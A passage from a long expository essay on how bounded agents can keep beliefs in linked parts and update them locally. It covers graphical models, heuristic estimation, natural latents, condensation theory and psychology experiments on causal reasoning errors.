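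When influence decays like this, an agent can answer a question about one variable using only the surrounding part of the network. *Efficient Localized Inference for Large Graphical Models* (2017) takes this approach. In *Algorithmic Locality of Quantum Tensor Network Belief Propagation*, Midha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a change in one place affects the messages of belief propagation less and less with distance, so it is enough to recalculate the messages nearby. This is close to what Wentworth's picture requires, but the proof is for networks that describe certain quantum systems, under a strict condition that keeps the influence of one message on the next small.

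When links are strong, the effect of an update may not fade with distance. On a very large square grid, once each link makes a difference of more than about 0.41, learning the value of one variable shifts the probabilities of others at any distance. Information also travels without loss when each link is certain, as when people in a line repeat a message word for word. And some beliefs are closely linked to many others. A traveller who discovers that their watch is an hour slow has to revise their beliefs about the train, the lunch reservation and whether the museum is still open, all of which are only one or two links away. Whether most human beliefs are more like the bird or the watch is an empirical question, and the mathematics only shows what would follow in each case.

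### Choosing which variables to leave out

Wentworth's agent keeps a large model and consults a small part of it. Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, ask which part to use. They give each variable a penalty and look for the smaller model that minimises the total penalty of its variables plus the error in its answer, measured by relative entropy.

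In one of Icard and Goodman's examples, a weather forecaster sees sun or clouds each day and infers whether the air pressure is high or low. Every past day is relevant in principle. Icard and Goodman set the penalty for each extra day at 0.02 and varied how fast the pressure changes. The best model never included more than three days, and one was enough when the pressure changed quickly. Slow mixing therefore makes it worthwhile to remember more of the past, and it also makes past errors last longer in Boyen and Koller's method.

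Their second example is Mary, who is wearing cycling gloves. She may be about to go cycling, and so have her bicycle with her, or she may have lost her other gloves. With one set of numbers, the probability that she has her bicycle is 0.67. An agent who forgets that she may have lost her other gloves gets 0.96, which is a large error. But if the agent answers by imagining a single possible situation and saying what is true in it, it is right 66% of the time with this smaller model and only 56% with the full one, because the overconfident model leads it to give the more likely answer more often.

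This advantage comes from the agent's unusual habit of answering from a single sample. Someone who always gave the likelier answer would be right 67% of the time with either model. Averaged over all the settings Icard and Goodman tried, ignoring the lost gloves lowered the single-sample agent's accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points, so dropping the variable is worthwhile if thinking about it takes even a little effort.

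Icard and Goodman identify the best small model by comparing each candidate with the full model. An agent with enough computing power to do that wouldn't need the small model. A bounded agent would have to learn from experience which variables it can usually ignore, or use a rule of thumb such as distance in the network, and either way it would sometimes leave out an important one.

### Stored answers that go stale

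An agent that updates lazily relies on cached answers, which it worked out earlier. Suppose it has stored a probability of 0.037 that someone slips on the pavement. It learns that it has rained, raises its belief that the pavement is wet to 0.9, and stops there. It still puts the chance of slipping on a wet pavement at 0.1. These beliefs contradict one another, because the probability that the pavement is wet and someone slips is now 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, more than twice the stored probability of a slip.

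Wentworth notes that goals can go stale in the same way. Someone who wanted a car for commuting may still want one after they start working from home, because they stored the conclusion that a car is valuable and never rechecked the reason. The agent can detect these inconsistencies locally, by checking whether each stored value fits its neighbours, but correcting one may set off a long series of others. Wentworth suggests that this is when an agent needs to stop and reflect.

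Programmers have a partial remedy. A spreadsheet can mark every cell that depends on a changed figure as out of date, and recalculate it only when someone looks at it. An agent that did this would know which of its beliefs not to trust. But the marks still have to spread through the network, and in a densely connected one they would soon cover almost every belief, including the many that would barely change.

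### Presuming independence until shown otherwise

Cutting links, leaving out variables and stopping early all amount to treating some quantities as unrelated. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes making this an explicit rule of reasoning. If an agent has estimates for two quantities and knows nothing about how they are related, it should estimate their product by multiplying the estimates, and revise the result if it later finds a connection.

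Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in uncertainty about calculations, which ordinary Bayesian reasoning leaves out. An ideal Bayesian agent knows every consequence of what it knows, so unlike a bounded agent, it has no doubts about arithmetic. They start with the example of twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. A number around *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If *x* being prime is independent of *x* + 2 being prime, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln *N*)². Adding this up over all numbers gives infinitely many pairs. Mathematicians have since found corrections, such as accounting for the fact that *x* + 2 is odd whenever *x* is, which together raise the estimated probability by about 30%.

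The same argument predicts infinitely many pairs of primes *x* and *x* + 1. There is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. The agent would be certain of the false prediction until it noticed this. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities reflect only the role of chance in the estimate, not the risk that the agent has overlooked a connection.

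Christiano and colleagues also apply the rule to a small logic circuit with three random inputs. If the agent treats the inputs to every gate as independent, it estimates that the circuit outputs 1 with probability 30/64, or 0.47, but the true probability is 0.25. The estimate is wrong because it ignores that two of the gates share an input. The loopy propagation example had the same problem, because it ignored that wet pavements and dark skies have the same cause. The agent could track correlations as well as single probabilities, but the best general method they found for this often gives "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. They list six properties that a good estimator should have, including that the order of the arguments doesn't change its answer. They know of no estimator that has all six.

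*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators (2024)* adds the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts that its estimate is too low, the estimate should already be higher. According to *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did this work, turned in 2025 to the more concrete goal of predicting the outputs of neural networks better than random sampling can. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this goal, that if an agent can estimate something by sampling, it can estimate it at least as well from that thing's structure.

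The conjecture holds in at least one simple case. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of neural networks with random weights without running any inputs through them, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They start with the distribution of the inputs and work out an approximate distribution for each layer in turn. At each layer they keep the averages, the correlations between pairs of units and, when they need more accuracy, the dependence within larger groups. They treat any dependence they don't track as absent. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning a factor of ten million, in some cases by more than 100 times. They prove that the advantage over sampling grows with the width of the network, but they expect the errors to grow with its depth. Random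 weights also leave most pairs of units only weakly correlated. Training can create much stronger correlations, which a method that presumes independence would have to find first.

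## Hidden variables and the cost of finding good ones

All the methods described so far start from a network that somebody has already drawn. The fourth premise is that a bounded agent can find a good network itself, within its limited resources. To do this, it has to choose the links and think of useful variables that it never observes.

### One variable in place of many links

A latent variable is one that an agent never observes directly but includes in its model because it accounts for dependence among other variables. The alarm is a latent variable for a homeowner who is away and hears only from the neighbours. Removing it raised the number of probabilities from 10 to 14, even though the model had one fewer variable.

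The saving is much larger when many variables depend on each other. Wentworth notes that things with bark also tend to have leaves, wood, roots and a branching trunk. An agent that recorded 20 such traits and linked each one to all the earlier ones would need 2^20 − 1 numbers, just over a million. If it adds a hidden variable for whether the thing is a tree, and the traits are conditionally independent given that variable, it needs only 41 numbers, one for how common trees are and two for each trait.

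A child who asks why things with bark also have roots may hear that it's because they're trees. Wentworth grants that this may not be much of an explanation, but thinks it reflects how people's beliefs are organised. Biologists in the early twentieth century reasoned similarly when they found that some species shared many traits. They inferred, sometimes wrongly, that these species had a common ancestor, which nobody had observed.

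Even among trees, traits aren't quite independent, since needles and cones usually occur together. The agent can add a second hidden variable for conifers, which takes a few more numbers, and keep adding variables until the remaining dependence is too weak to matter.

The statistician Brian Everitt warned in 1984 against treating hidden variables as real things yet to be measured. In a passage quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), he describes "verbal ability" as shorthand for the correlations between certain tests. An agent that uses hidden variables only to save memory can accept this, because 41 numbers take up less memory than a million whether or not tree-ness is real.

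### Three hundred greasy blocks

Pollock invented a puzzle to show that Bayesian networks can't represent some simple situations. There are 300 numbered blocks on a table, and a button for each. Half of the blocks are greasy, but nobody knows which. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, and the player earns $100 if it succeeds. The arm always lifts a clean block, but it lifts a greasy one with probability 0.1. The player has 300 turns, and between turns can pay $1 to see which blocks are left. Everyone Pollock tried it on immediately gave the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look.

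Pollock argues that no network small enough to store can represent this puzzle. If the network includes greasiness, he says, it must contain a cycle, because greasiness affects whether a block stays on the table, and staying on the table affects how likely the block is to be greasy. If the network leaves greasiness out, the outcome for each block depends on what happened to all the others, and he says representing those dependencies takes 2^300 probabilities.

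But there is no cycle. The network needs an arrow from greasiness to outcome, because grease makes the arm fail. A failure also makes grease more probable, but this doesn't require an arrow back from outcome to greasiness, just as a neighbour's call made a burglary more probable without an arrow from the call to the burglary.

The blocks are linked only because exactly 150 of them are greasy. An agent can represent this with a hidden running count. It takes the blocks in numerical order and keeps track of how many so far are greasy. If *c* of the blocks before block *i* are greasy, then 150 − *c* of the remaining 301 − *i* are, so:

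P(block *i* is greasy | *c* greasy blocks before it) = (150 − *c*) / (301 − *i*)

Each count depends only on the previous one, so the counts form a chain. A count has at most 151 possible values, and the agent needs a probability for each value at each block, or 300 × 151 = 45,300 probabilities. About half of these are for counts that can't occur, such as 100 greasy blocks among the first ten. The agent also needs the arm's two success rates. Passing messages along the chain takes about 90,000 multiplications in each direction, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

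A model without greasiness doesn't need 2^300 different numbers either, because if the player presses each button once, the probability that the arm lifts one block depends on how many of the others it has lifted, but not on which ones.

The link between any two blocks is also very weak. If the arm fails to lift the first block, that block must be greasy, which leaves 149 greasy blocks among the other 299. The probability that the second block is greasy therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.498, and the chance of lifting it rises from 0.550 to 0.552. An agent that treated the blocks as independent would make almost the same predictions, unless it had seen a very unusual run of successes or failures.

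It would also choose the same plan. A block the arm has tried and failed to lift must be greasy, so another attempt has a 0.1 chance of success. A block the player hasn't tried yet has at least that chance, whatever has happened to the others. Trying a new block is therefore never worse than retrying an old one, and the player has just enough turns to try each block once, so there is no reason to pay to look. This plan earns $15,900 on average.

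Pollock suspected that breaking the problem into separate blocks would solve it, but he knew of no generally sound method for finding such blocks. This is a stronger objection than the one about storage, because the running count that works here came from a person studying the puzzle, not from a general method.

### Searching for the best network

A program that learns a network from data usually scores networks by how well they fit the data and searches for ones with high scores. It can't try every network, because even ten variables allow about 4 × 10^18 of them.

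Chickering (1996), in *Learning Bayesian Networks is NP-Complete*, proved that this search is hard in general. He scored each network by its probability given the data, up to a constant factor. If each variable may have up to *K* parents, deciding whether any network scores above a given figure is NP-hard for every *K* greater than 1. If each variable may have at most one parent, the best network can be found quickly. Such networks are also the easiest to update, because they have no loops.

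Chickering's proof starts with another hard problem. Given a map of one-way streets, the task is to decide whether closing a certain number of them would make it impossible to drive in a circle. The proof turns this into a learning problem with only one record of data, in which every variable has the value 1, so all the difficulty comes from the agent's carefully constructed prior beliefs. The proof therefore left open the possibility that learning becomes easy with enough data.

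Chickering, Heckerman and Meek (2004), in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard*, ruled this out. They considered an agent with so much data that the best-scoring network is the simplest one able to represent the true distribution exactly. Finding that network is still NP-hard if each variable may have up to three parents, or up to any larger fixed number. It remains hard even with an oracle that instantly reports whether two variables are conditionally independent given some others. The result also covers data from a network with hidden variables, as when an agent has recorded rain and falls but has no concept of wetness.

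These theorems are about finding the best network in the worst case, and an agent can usually manage with a slightly worse one. A few unnecessary arrows mean storing some extra numbers, but the predictions needn't suffer much. Some programs are guaranteed to find the best network, and *Impact of Learning Strategies on the Quality of Bayesian Networks* reports that the networks they find consistently predict new data well. An agent can also spend years looking for a good network that it then uses every day, and it can learn from others, as most children learn the concept of a tree.

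Hidden variables make the search larger because there is no fixed list of them to choose from. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) shows that an agent can identify hidden concepts without assuming what type they are or how they produce the observations, if it sees sufficiently diverse classes of things. The data then contain enough information to pick out the concepts, but the result doesn't show that a bounded agent can do so with little computation.

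### Reusing the same part

An agent has less to learn if it can reuse the same small model. The network for the river needed 1,719 numbers for 20 days because each day had its own table. If the river behaves the same way every day, one table is enough, and the total drops to 99 (9 for the first day and 90 for the change from one day to the next), however many days there are. The agent also learns faster, because all 19 day-to-day changes in a 20-day record help to fill in the same table.

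Wentworth therefore compares an agent's model of the world to a computer program, in which small pieces call one another and sometimes themselves. For example, a program can define the factorial of *n* in a couple of lines, as *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1, but a diagram of every calculation it describes would have infinitely many nodes. Languages for writing models with uncertain quantities this way are called probabilistic programming languages.

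A program can thus describe more variables than the agent has room to list, which partly answers the worry that even a sparse network of the whole world would be too big. But this works only where the same patterns recur. If the river rises faster in spring, the shared table will be wrong unless it includes the season as an extra parent. An agent that has learned particular facts about a million different people still has to store them.

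Shorter descriptions don't necessarily make updating easier. If the disease spreads in the same way throughout the field of 100 by 100 plots, nine numbers describe the whole network: four for an ordinary plot, two for a plot on the northern edge, two for one on the western edge and one for the corner. But the network's treewidth is still 100. Finding the best program is also harder than finding the best network, because no algorithm can always find the shortest program that produces given data.

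### Two models of one die

Even if two agents both find efficient networks, they may not find the same one. Suppose they are watching someone roll a loaded die. One agent has a hidden variable for the die's bias and treats the rolls as conditionally independent given that bias. The other has no such variable and treats the rolls as correlated. It gives the next roll this probability of being a six:

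(number of sixes so far + 1) / (number of rolls so far + 6)

If the first agent began by treating all possible biases as equally likely, the two agents will always make identical predictions, so no number of rolls could show that one model is better than the other. After four sixes in ten rolls, for example, both give another six a probability of 5/16.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace this problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, but point out that people's concepts mostly do match. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. Those examples contain far too little information to pick out the word's meaning from everything it might mean, so babies must have narrowed down the possibilities before hearing it.

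### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which an agent can be sure that its latent variable is recoverable from another agent's, without knowing what the other agent's is. The two agents, Alice and Bob, must give the same probabilities for a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, and each must have a latent variable that fully accounts for the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

For example, suppose a coin toss picks a topic, either animals or tools. Someone then draws two words at random from that topic, with "cat" and "dog" as the possible animals and "hammer" and "saw" as the possible tools. The same word can come up twice. Alice's latent variable is the topic. It meets two conditions:

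- Mediation: the two words are conditionally independent given the topic.
- Redundancy: either word is enough to work out the topic.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Bob's variable must also satisfy mediation, but it doesn't have to satisfy redundancy. He might use the first word as his latent variable, since once he knows it, learning it again tells him nothing more about the second word. Alice's topic can still be worked out from Bob's variable, because anyone who knows the first word was "cat" knows the topic was animals.

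Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice uses a natural latent, Bob's latent variable determines hers, whichever mediating variable he chooses. Any variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. Both words carry the information about the topic, and they can share information only through Bob's variable. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could choose the first word or the second as his variable, so Alice's has to be recoverable from either word alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each can work out the other's.

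The result also holds approximately. Let *M* be a variable that roughly satisfies mediation and *R* one that roughly satisfies redundancy. Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The mutual information *I* measures how much two variables still reveal about each other. Then:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof in this notation. The left side is how uncertain *R* remains for someone who knows *M*. The right side adds up the amounts by which the two conditions fail. For example, if "crane" were added to both lists as a third word, one word in three would leave the topic completely open, so each redundancy term would be a third of a bit.

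Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. *R* is the majority result, heads or tails, in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, and seeing it leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about *R*, because *R* is in doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Since the flips are independent given the bias, knowing the bias also leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about *R*.

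The temperature of a gas is another example. Any sizeable region of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature accurately, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in distant regions are roughly independent. An agent that predicts one region from another must therefore have a variable from which the temperature can be recovered, even if the agent has no word for temperature.

### Where the guarantee runs out

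Many useful latent variables are not natural latents. Wetness makes rain and slipping conditionally independent, but an agent can't tell whether the pavement is wet just from whether someone slipped. Learning whether someone slipped reduces its uncertainty about wetness only from 0.88 bits to 0.85 bits on average. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that another agent with the same beliefs about rain and slipping will have a variable for wetness. People probably agree about wetness because they have better evidence of it. Someone who sees the pavement shine and someone who feels it can both tell that it is wet.

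Whether a variable is redundant also depends on how the agents divide up their observations. A die's bias is nearly redundant across two batches of 1,000 rolls, but far from redundant across single rolls, because one roll reveals very little about it. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* describes the bias in the two-batch case as both the smallest summary of what one batch reveals about the other and the most information that can be calculated from either batch alone. The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob agree on such a division.

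The theorem also does not account for the computation required. Bob's latent variable could contain the topic in a scrambled form that Alice would need a billion years to decode, and the topic would still be recoverable in the theorem's sense. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even when a translation exists, the agents have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser definition, which allows a natural latent to include random noise that can't be calculated from either observation. They thought they had proved in 2025 that wherever such a latent exists, a strict one does too, at least approximately, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, produced a new proof with the help of AI models and checked it in Lean. The strict latent's total error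 is at most 1,771 times that of the loose one. Readers have since reduced this factor to 96, and it can't be reduced below 1.948. With a factor of 96, a loose latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a strict one with an error of at most 0.096 bits, so the guarantee is useful only when the loose latent is very nearly exact.

If an agent doesn't yet have a candidate, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* proposes a way to construct a natural latent in principle. The agent draws new values for all the variables at once, each conditional on the old values of the others. With two long batches of flips, the new batches would differ in detail from the old ones but would still reveal the coin's bias. But the agent must already have a model it can draw from.

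### Notebooks with tags

A natural latent is a single package of information that all the observations share. An agent's beliefs about animals are more complicated, because some apply to every animal, some only to birds, and some only to one parrot. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) deals with many overlapping latent variables at once.

Demski (2025), in a review called *Condensation*, gives the example of an information desk. Each visitor asks one or more questions, and a clerk answers them from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. A good arrangement keeps the total amount of text fetched as small as possible. Ordinary data compression would put everything into one short but unreadable notebook, which the clerk would have to fetch every time.

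Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, works this out for three words drawn from the same topic, using the same four words as above. Each word takes two bits to write down, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. The clerk then has to read the following number of bits:

| Arrangement | Question about one word | About two words | About all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notebook for each word | 2 | 4 | 6 |
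| One compressed notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A topic notebook, plus one for each choice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only the third arrangement reaches the minimum for every question, a property Eisenstat calls perfect condensation. It also gives the topic its own notebook, as most people would. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) calls the advantage of such arrangements "local relevance", meaning that an agent can answer a typical question from a small part of what it knows. A bounded agent that updates locally needs a similar property.

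Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same data must largely agree. If a notebook in one condensation is grouped with all the others there whose tags include all of its own, the group's combined contents can be worked out from the corresponding notebooks in the other condensation, and vice versa. A more complicated version of the theorem covers condensations that are only nearly perfect. Gillen and Chiang (2026) show in *A summary of condensation* that the agreement between natural latents is a special case.

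According to Gillen and Chiang, perfect condensation requires each latent variable to be recoverable from any single observation it contributes to. Demski points out that some data don't allow perfect condensation even approximately. One example is a staircase with a switch at each end and a light that is on whenever the switches are in different positions. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other, then any two of the three facts (the two switch positions and whether the light is on) are independent, but together they determine the third. Storing each fact in its own notebook takes three bits, although two would be enough to answer a question about everything. If the agent stores only the switch positions, it has to read two bits to answer a one-bit question about the light.

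Demski also objects that condensation counts only the effort of fetching information and puts no limit on how much the clerk can calculate. The rule that visitors ask all their questions at once seems artificial too, but the theory needs it because if visitors always asked one question at a time, the clerk could keep a separate notebook for each answer and would gain nothing from shared concepts.

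The theory describes what a good arrangement looks like but not how to find one. Kirchner notes that the number of possible sets of tags doubles with each word, so three words have 7 and fifty would have about 10^15. The agreement theorem would therefore be more useful for comparing two agents that had already organised their beliefs well than for helping a bounded agent organise its own.

Agents may also agree less closely than in the example of the topic. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, considers a random walk, which moves up or down one step at a time. Given the position at any moment, the earlier and later parts of the walk are independent, so an agent can organise its beliefs around the positions at a few chosen times. Another agent could choose different times. Eisenstat expects that a few of one agent's variables would then roughly determine each of the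 other's, but the variables wouldn't match one to one.

### What the agent wants to know

In a perfect condensation, one arrangement is best for every question, however often each comes up. For the staircase light, the best arrangement depends on which questions are most common. An electrician who usually checks the light and both switches together should store only the switches and work out the light from them. Someone who usually just wants to know whether the light is on should store that fact separately. Both have the same beliefs about how the light works, but their different purposes give them reason to divide those beliefs differently.

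Control theorists have shown that, under fairly general conditions, an agent with unlimited computing power can act optimally in two separate steps. It first works out the probabilities of the world's hidden states from its observations, then chooses the best action given those probabilities. Its goals affect only the second step. A bounded agent can't work out every probability, so it has to consider its goals when deciding which ones to track.

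The player in Pollock's puzzle can choose the best plan without tracking which blocks are greasy, but someone who had to clean the greasy blocks would need a variable for each block. Some hidden variables matter because an agent cares about them directly, as when someone wants a friend to be happy and not just to look happy.

But an agent that represents only what serves its present goals will have to build a new model when those goals change. Many facts about rocks were of little use until people learned to smelt metal. An agent that expects its goals to change has reason to keep a more general model, and two such agents are more likely to use the same concepts. The agreement theorems can't guarantee this, because they apply only to observations that both agents try to predict. The theorems don't imply that an agent that has never had reason to think about rocks will share another agent's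 concepts of ore and metal.

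## Whether people and brains update beliefs this way

The fifth premise is that real bounded minds keep their beliefs in linked parts and revise them locally. This could mean that people's judgements match the probabilities a network would give, that people store something like a network, or that they update it by something like message passing. Evidence for one of these isn't automatically evidence for the others. In the pavement example, the full table and the chain gave the same answers, so a person's answers wouldn't show which of the two they had stored. Someone who stored the chain could also answer questions by imagining a few rainy and dry days, without passing any messages.

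### A shared store of graphs

In *Unifying the Mind*, Danks (2014) argues that different kinds of thinking draw on the same store of representations, which have roughly the structure of graphical models. He proposes this to explain how easily we move between diagnosis, prediction and choice. Someone who sees their dog limping infers that its leg hurts, predicts that a walk would make it worse, and decides to stay at home, all in what feels like a single train of thought. On this account, someone who tries the switches in an unfamiliar room learns a link from one switch to the light, and can then use that link both to decide what to press and to work out why the light is off.

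Danks thinks the graphs also explain how people attend to what is relevant. The links record which things can bear on which, and the current values of the variables determine what matters at the moment. As with Fodor's worry about botany and astronomy, this helps only with links a person already has.

In much of the book, Danks translates existing theories of causal learning, concepts and decision-making into operations on graphical models. Because the framework can express even theories that make conflicting predictions, these translations are weak evidence that minds use it. Transfer between tasks would be better evidence. If people learn a causal link while making choices and then use it without prompting when they sort things into categories, the two processes probably use the same stored knowledge.

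Danks doesn't claim that every mental representation is a graphical model. He makes an exception for causal perception, as when someone simply sees one billiard ball knock another away. Others doubt that probabilities belong in the account at all. Khemlani, Barbey and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *Causal reasoning with mental models*, propose that "A causes B" means that B occurs whenever A does, and "A enables B" means that B can occur when A does. On their view, people reason by going through the possibilities that such statements allow. Sloman and Lagnado (2015), in *Causality in Thought*, regard Bayesian networks as the best standard for how people should reason about causes, but as an incomplete account of how people do.

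### Two persistent errors

A person who reasons with a Bayesian network should ignore information that the network makes irrelevant, and should consider one cause of an event less likely after learning that another was present ("explaining away"). In a 2014 review of experiments, the psychologists Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie found that people often reason accurately about causes but tend not to do either of these things fully. Most of the experiments only described the causes in words, so participants had to guess how strong the links were.

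In *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, Rottman and Hastie (2015) taught 51 students about three systems of bodily measurements, such as how much water, protein and fructose a person absorbs. For each system, the students saw a diagram with arrows and then data from 32 cases, one at a time. Afterwards, they answered questions and earned eight cents for each correct answer.

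In one system, the three variables formed a chain. Each variable after the first was high 75% of the time when its cause was high, and 25% of the time otherwise. If the middle variable is high, the first is high with probability 0.75, whether the last is high or low. But the students' average estimate of this probability was 0.78 when the last variable was high and 0.59 when it was low. Psychologists call this a Markov violation, after the Markov condition, the rule that determines which variables in a network are independent. Across all three systems, 44 of the 51 students tended to err in this direction.

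In another system, two independent causes had the same effect. The students knew that the effect was present and judged how probable one of the causes was:

| What the student knew about the other cause | Correct answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| It was present | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Nothing | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| It was absent | 1.00 | 0.69 |

In the data, whenever the effect occurred without one cause, the other cause was present. Only four of the 32 cases were of this kind, so a careful student might hesitate to give the other cause a probability of 100%. A cautious rule like the one for the loaded die would give it 5/6, or 0.83, when the first cause was absent and 0.58 when the first cause was present. The students' answers in these two situations were almost identical, so caution about small samples doesn't explain the result.

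Some weak explaining away is reasonable, because real effects usually have causes that nobody has mentioned. Suppose two causes are each present half the time, and each produces the effect half the time when present. If the effect occurs and there are no other possible causes, one cause should be 40 percentage points more probable when the other is known to be absent than when it is known to be present. If unlisted causes also produce the effect 30% of the time, the difference should be only about 12 points.

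People seem to allow for unlisted causes. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) reanalysed the answers of 48 students who had read short stories about two causes of one effect, with no numbers given. The students' answers differed by about 10 points depending on whether the other cause was present. The researchers fitted a noisy-OR network with an extra parameter for unlisted causes. They found that the students relied less on the stated causes, and allowed more for others, than most of the more than 20 language models that answered the same questions. Most of the models also explained away strongly and treated the two causes as independent, so the questions can be answered by taking the stories at face value.

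But unlisted causes can't explain the answers in the table. Rottman and Hastie had told the students to assume that only the three variables mattered, and the effect never occurred in the data without at least one of its causes.

Another defence of the students is that "high" and "low" are coarse descriptions. If the middle variable is high and the last one is low, perhaps the middle one is only just high, which would make the first less likely to be high. Rottman and Hastie tested this by giving 50 other students numbers from 0 to 100 instead, which reduced the errors but did not remove them. In the chain, the irrelevant variable no longer had a statistically clear influence, although it still did when one cause had two effects. The students also began to explain away. For each extra point on one cause, they should have lowered their estimate of the other by 0.8 points, but the median student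 lowered it by 0.44.

Rehder and Waldmann, in *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, attribute both errors to an associative bias they call the rich-get-richer principle. The more of a system's variables are present, the more people expect the others to be present. This would make causes seem to occur together, which would cancel some or all of the explaining away.

### A short walk through a correct network

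A person could also make these errors with a perfectly correct network by consulting it too briefly. Davis and Rehder, in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, propose that people answer causal questions by imagining a series of concrete situations. Their model, the mutation sampler, works as follows:

1. Imagine a situation in which every variable is present, or one in which every variable is absent.
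2. Pick one variable at random and consider changing it.
3. If the changed situation is at least as probable as the current one, move to it. If it is only a third as probable, move to it with probability one third, and so on.
4. Count the situation you are now in, even if you haven't moved.
5. Repeat from the second step, for about a dozen situations in all, and answer the question from the counts.

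The third step needs only the table for the changed variable and the tables for its children, so the person never has to work out the full joint distribution. The sampler therefore uses factorised beliefs without passing messages.

The counts would match the true probabilities after thousands of steps, but after only a few they still overrepresent the situations where the walk began. In Rottman and Hastie's chain, suppose someone imagines only four situations each time, and we pool the counts from many such attempts. When the middle variable is known to be high, the last variable should not affect the probability that the first is high. Yet the estimate of that probability is 0.87 if the last is high and 0.75 if it is low, even though every stored number is right. With twelve situations, the estimates are 0.79 and 0.75.

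The students' error looked slightly different. Their answer was about right when the last variable was high, but too low when that variable was low. The sampler can also produce this pattern. In more than a third of twelve-situation walks, the person never imagines a case in which the middle variable is high and the last one is low. With no such cases to count, the model defaults to 50%, which lowers the average.

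Davis and Rehder compared the sampler with standard Bayesian networks on judgements from over 1,700 participants, covering predictions, categories and choices of intervention. The sampler consistently fitted better. This is encouraging, but Davis and Rehder already knew which errors people make when choosing where the sampler's walk should start. Successful predictions about new situations would be stronger evidence.

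### Predicting when the errors stop

Rehder (2025) made such a prediction in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*. Suppose low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings, and each of these makes people change jobs less often. Deficits and savings are then independent for someone who knows the interest rate but nothing about job changes. The sampler predicts that people will make the usual error of treating them as dependent, because its walk starts with all four variables present or all four absent.

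If one of the two links into job mobility is preventive instead, no combination of values fits all four links, because interest rates then raise job mobility through one path and lower it through the other. Rehder assumed that people would then have no natural starting point and would begin anywhere, so the error should disappear.

It largely did. Among 112 students, the average violation was 9.6 points when all the links were positive and 2.5 points in each of two groups with one preventive link, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. This result is hard to explain by supposing that students suspected a hidden factor behind both deficits and savings, because Rehder had changed only a link further down. The statistical comparison of models adds little, because in the groups with a preventive link the sampler fitted almost equally well with and without the usual starting points.

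The sampler also predicts that people will answer the same question differently on different occasions, because each walk is random. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* studied this using several equivalent versions of each question. According to Rehder, the sampler explained the variation better than clumsy responses or misread questions did.

Deadlines did not increase Markov violations or failures to explain away, which is evidence against the idea that these errors come from stopping too soon. In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024) gave participants 6, 9 or 20 seconds per question, using networks with the same probabilities as Rottman and Hastie's. Average error rose from 12.6 points with 20 seconds to 14.5 with 6 seconds, and hurried answers were closer to 50%, but the two errors stayed the same size. A second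 experiment also found that deadlines had no effect on them.

Kolvoort and colleagues excluded 15 of the 41 participants in the first experiment and 20 of the 37 in the second, because their answers were no more accurate than answering 50% every time. The result therefore applies to people who understood the task, but those are also the people the sampler should describe best.

Defenders of the sampler could reply that people finish their dozen steps well within six seconds, but they would then have to explain why people stop there when they have time for more. The participants also answered 50% on only about 5% of questions, and no more often under shorter deadlines, which doesn't fit a model that often has nothing to count and so answers 50%. *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments* avoids these extra 50% answers by combining the counts with a prior, which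 pulls the answer towards the middle after a short walk without making it exactly 50%.

The sampler has also done badly as a model of how people judge what might have happened. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another. Each student made 56 judgements, such as how likely a particular mouse would have been to have one hormone if it had lacked another. The version of the sampler for such questions, which starts its walk from what actually happened, was the best model for only 10% of the students.

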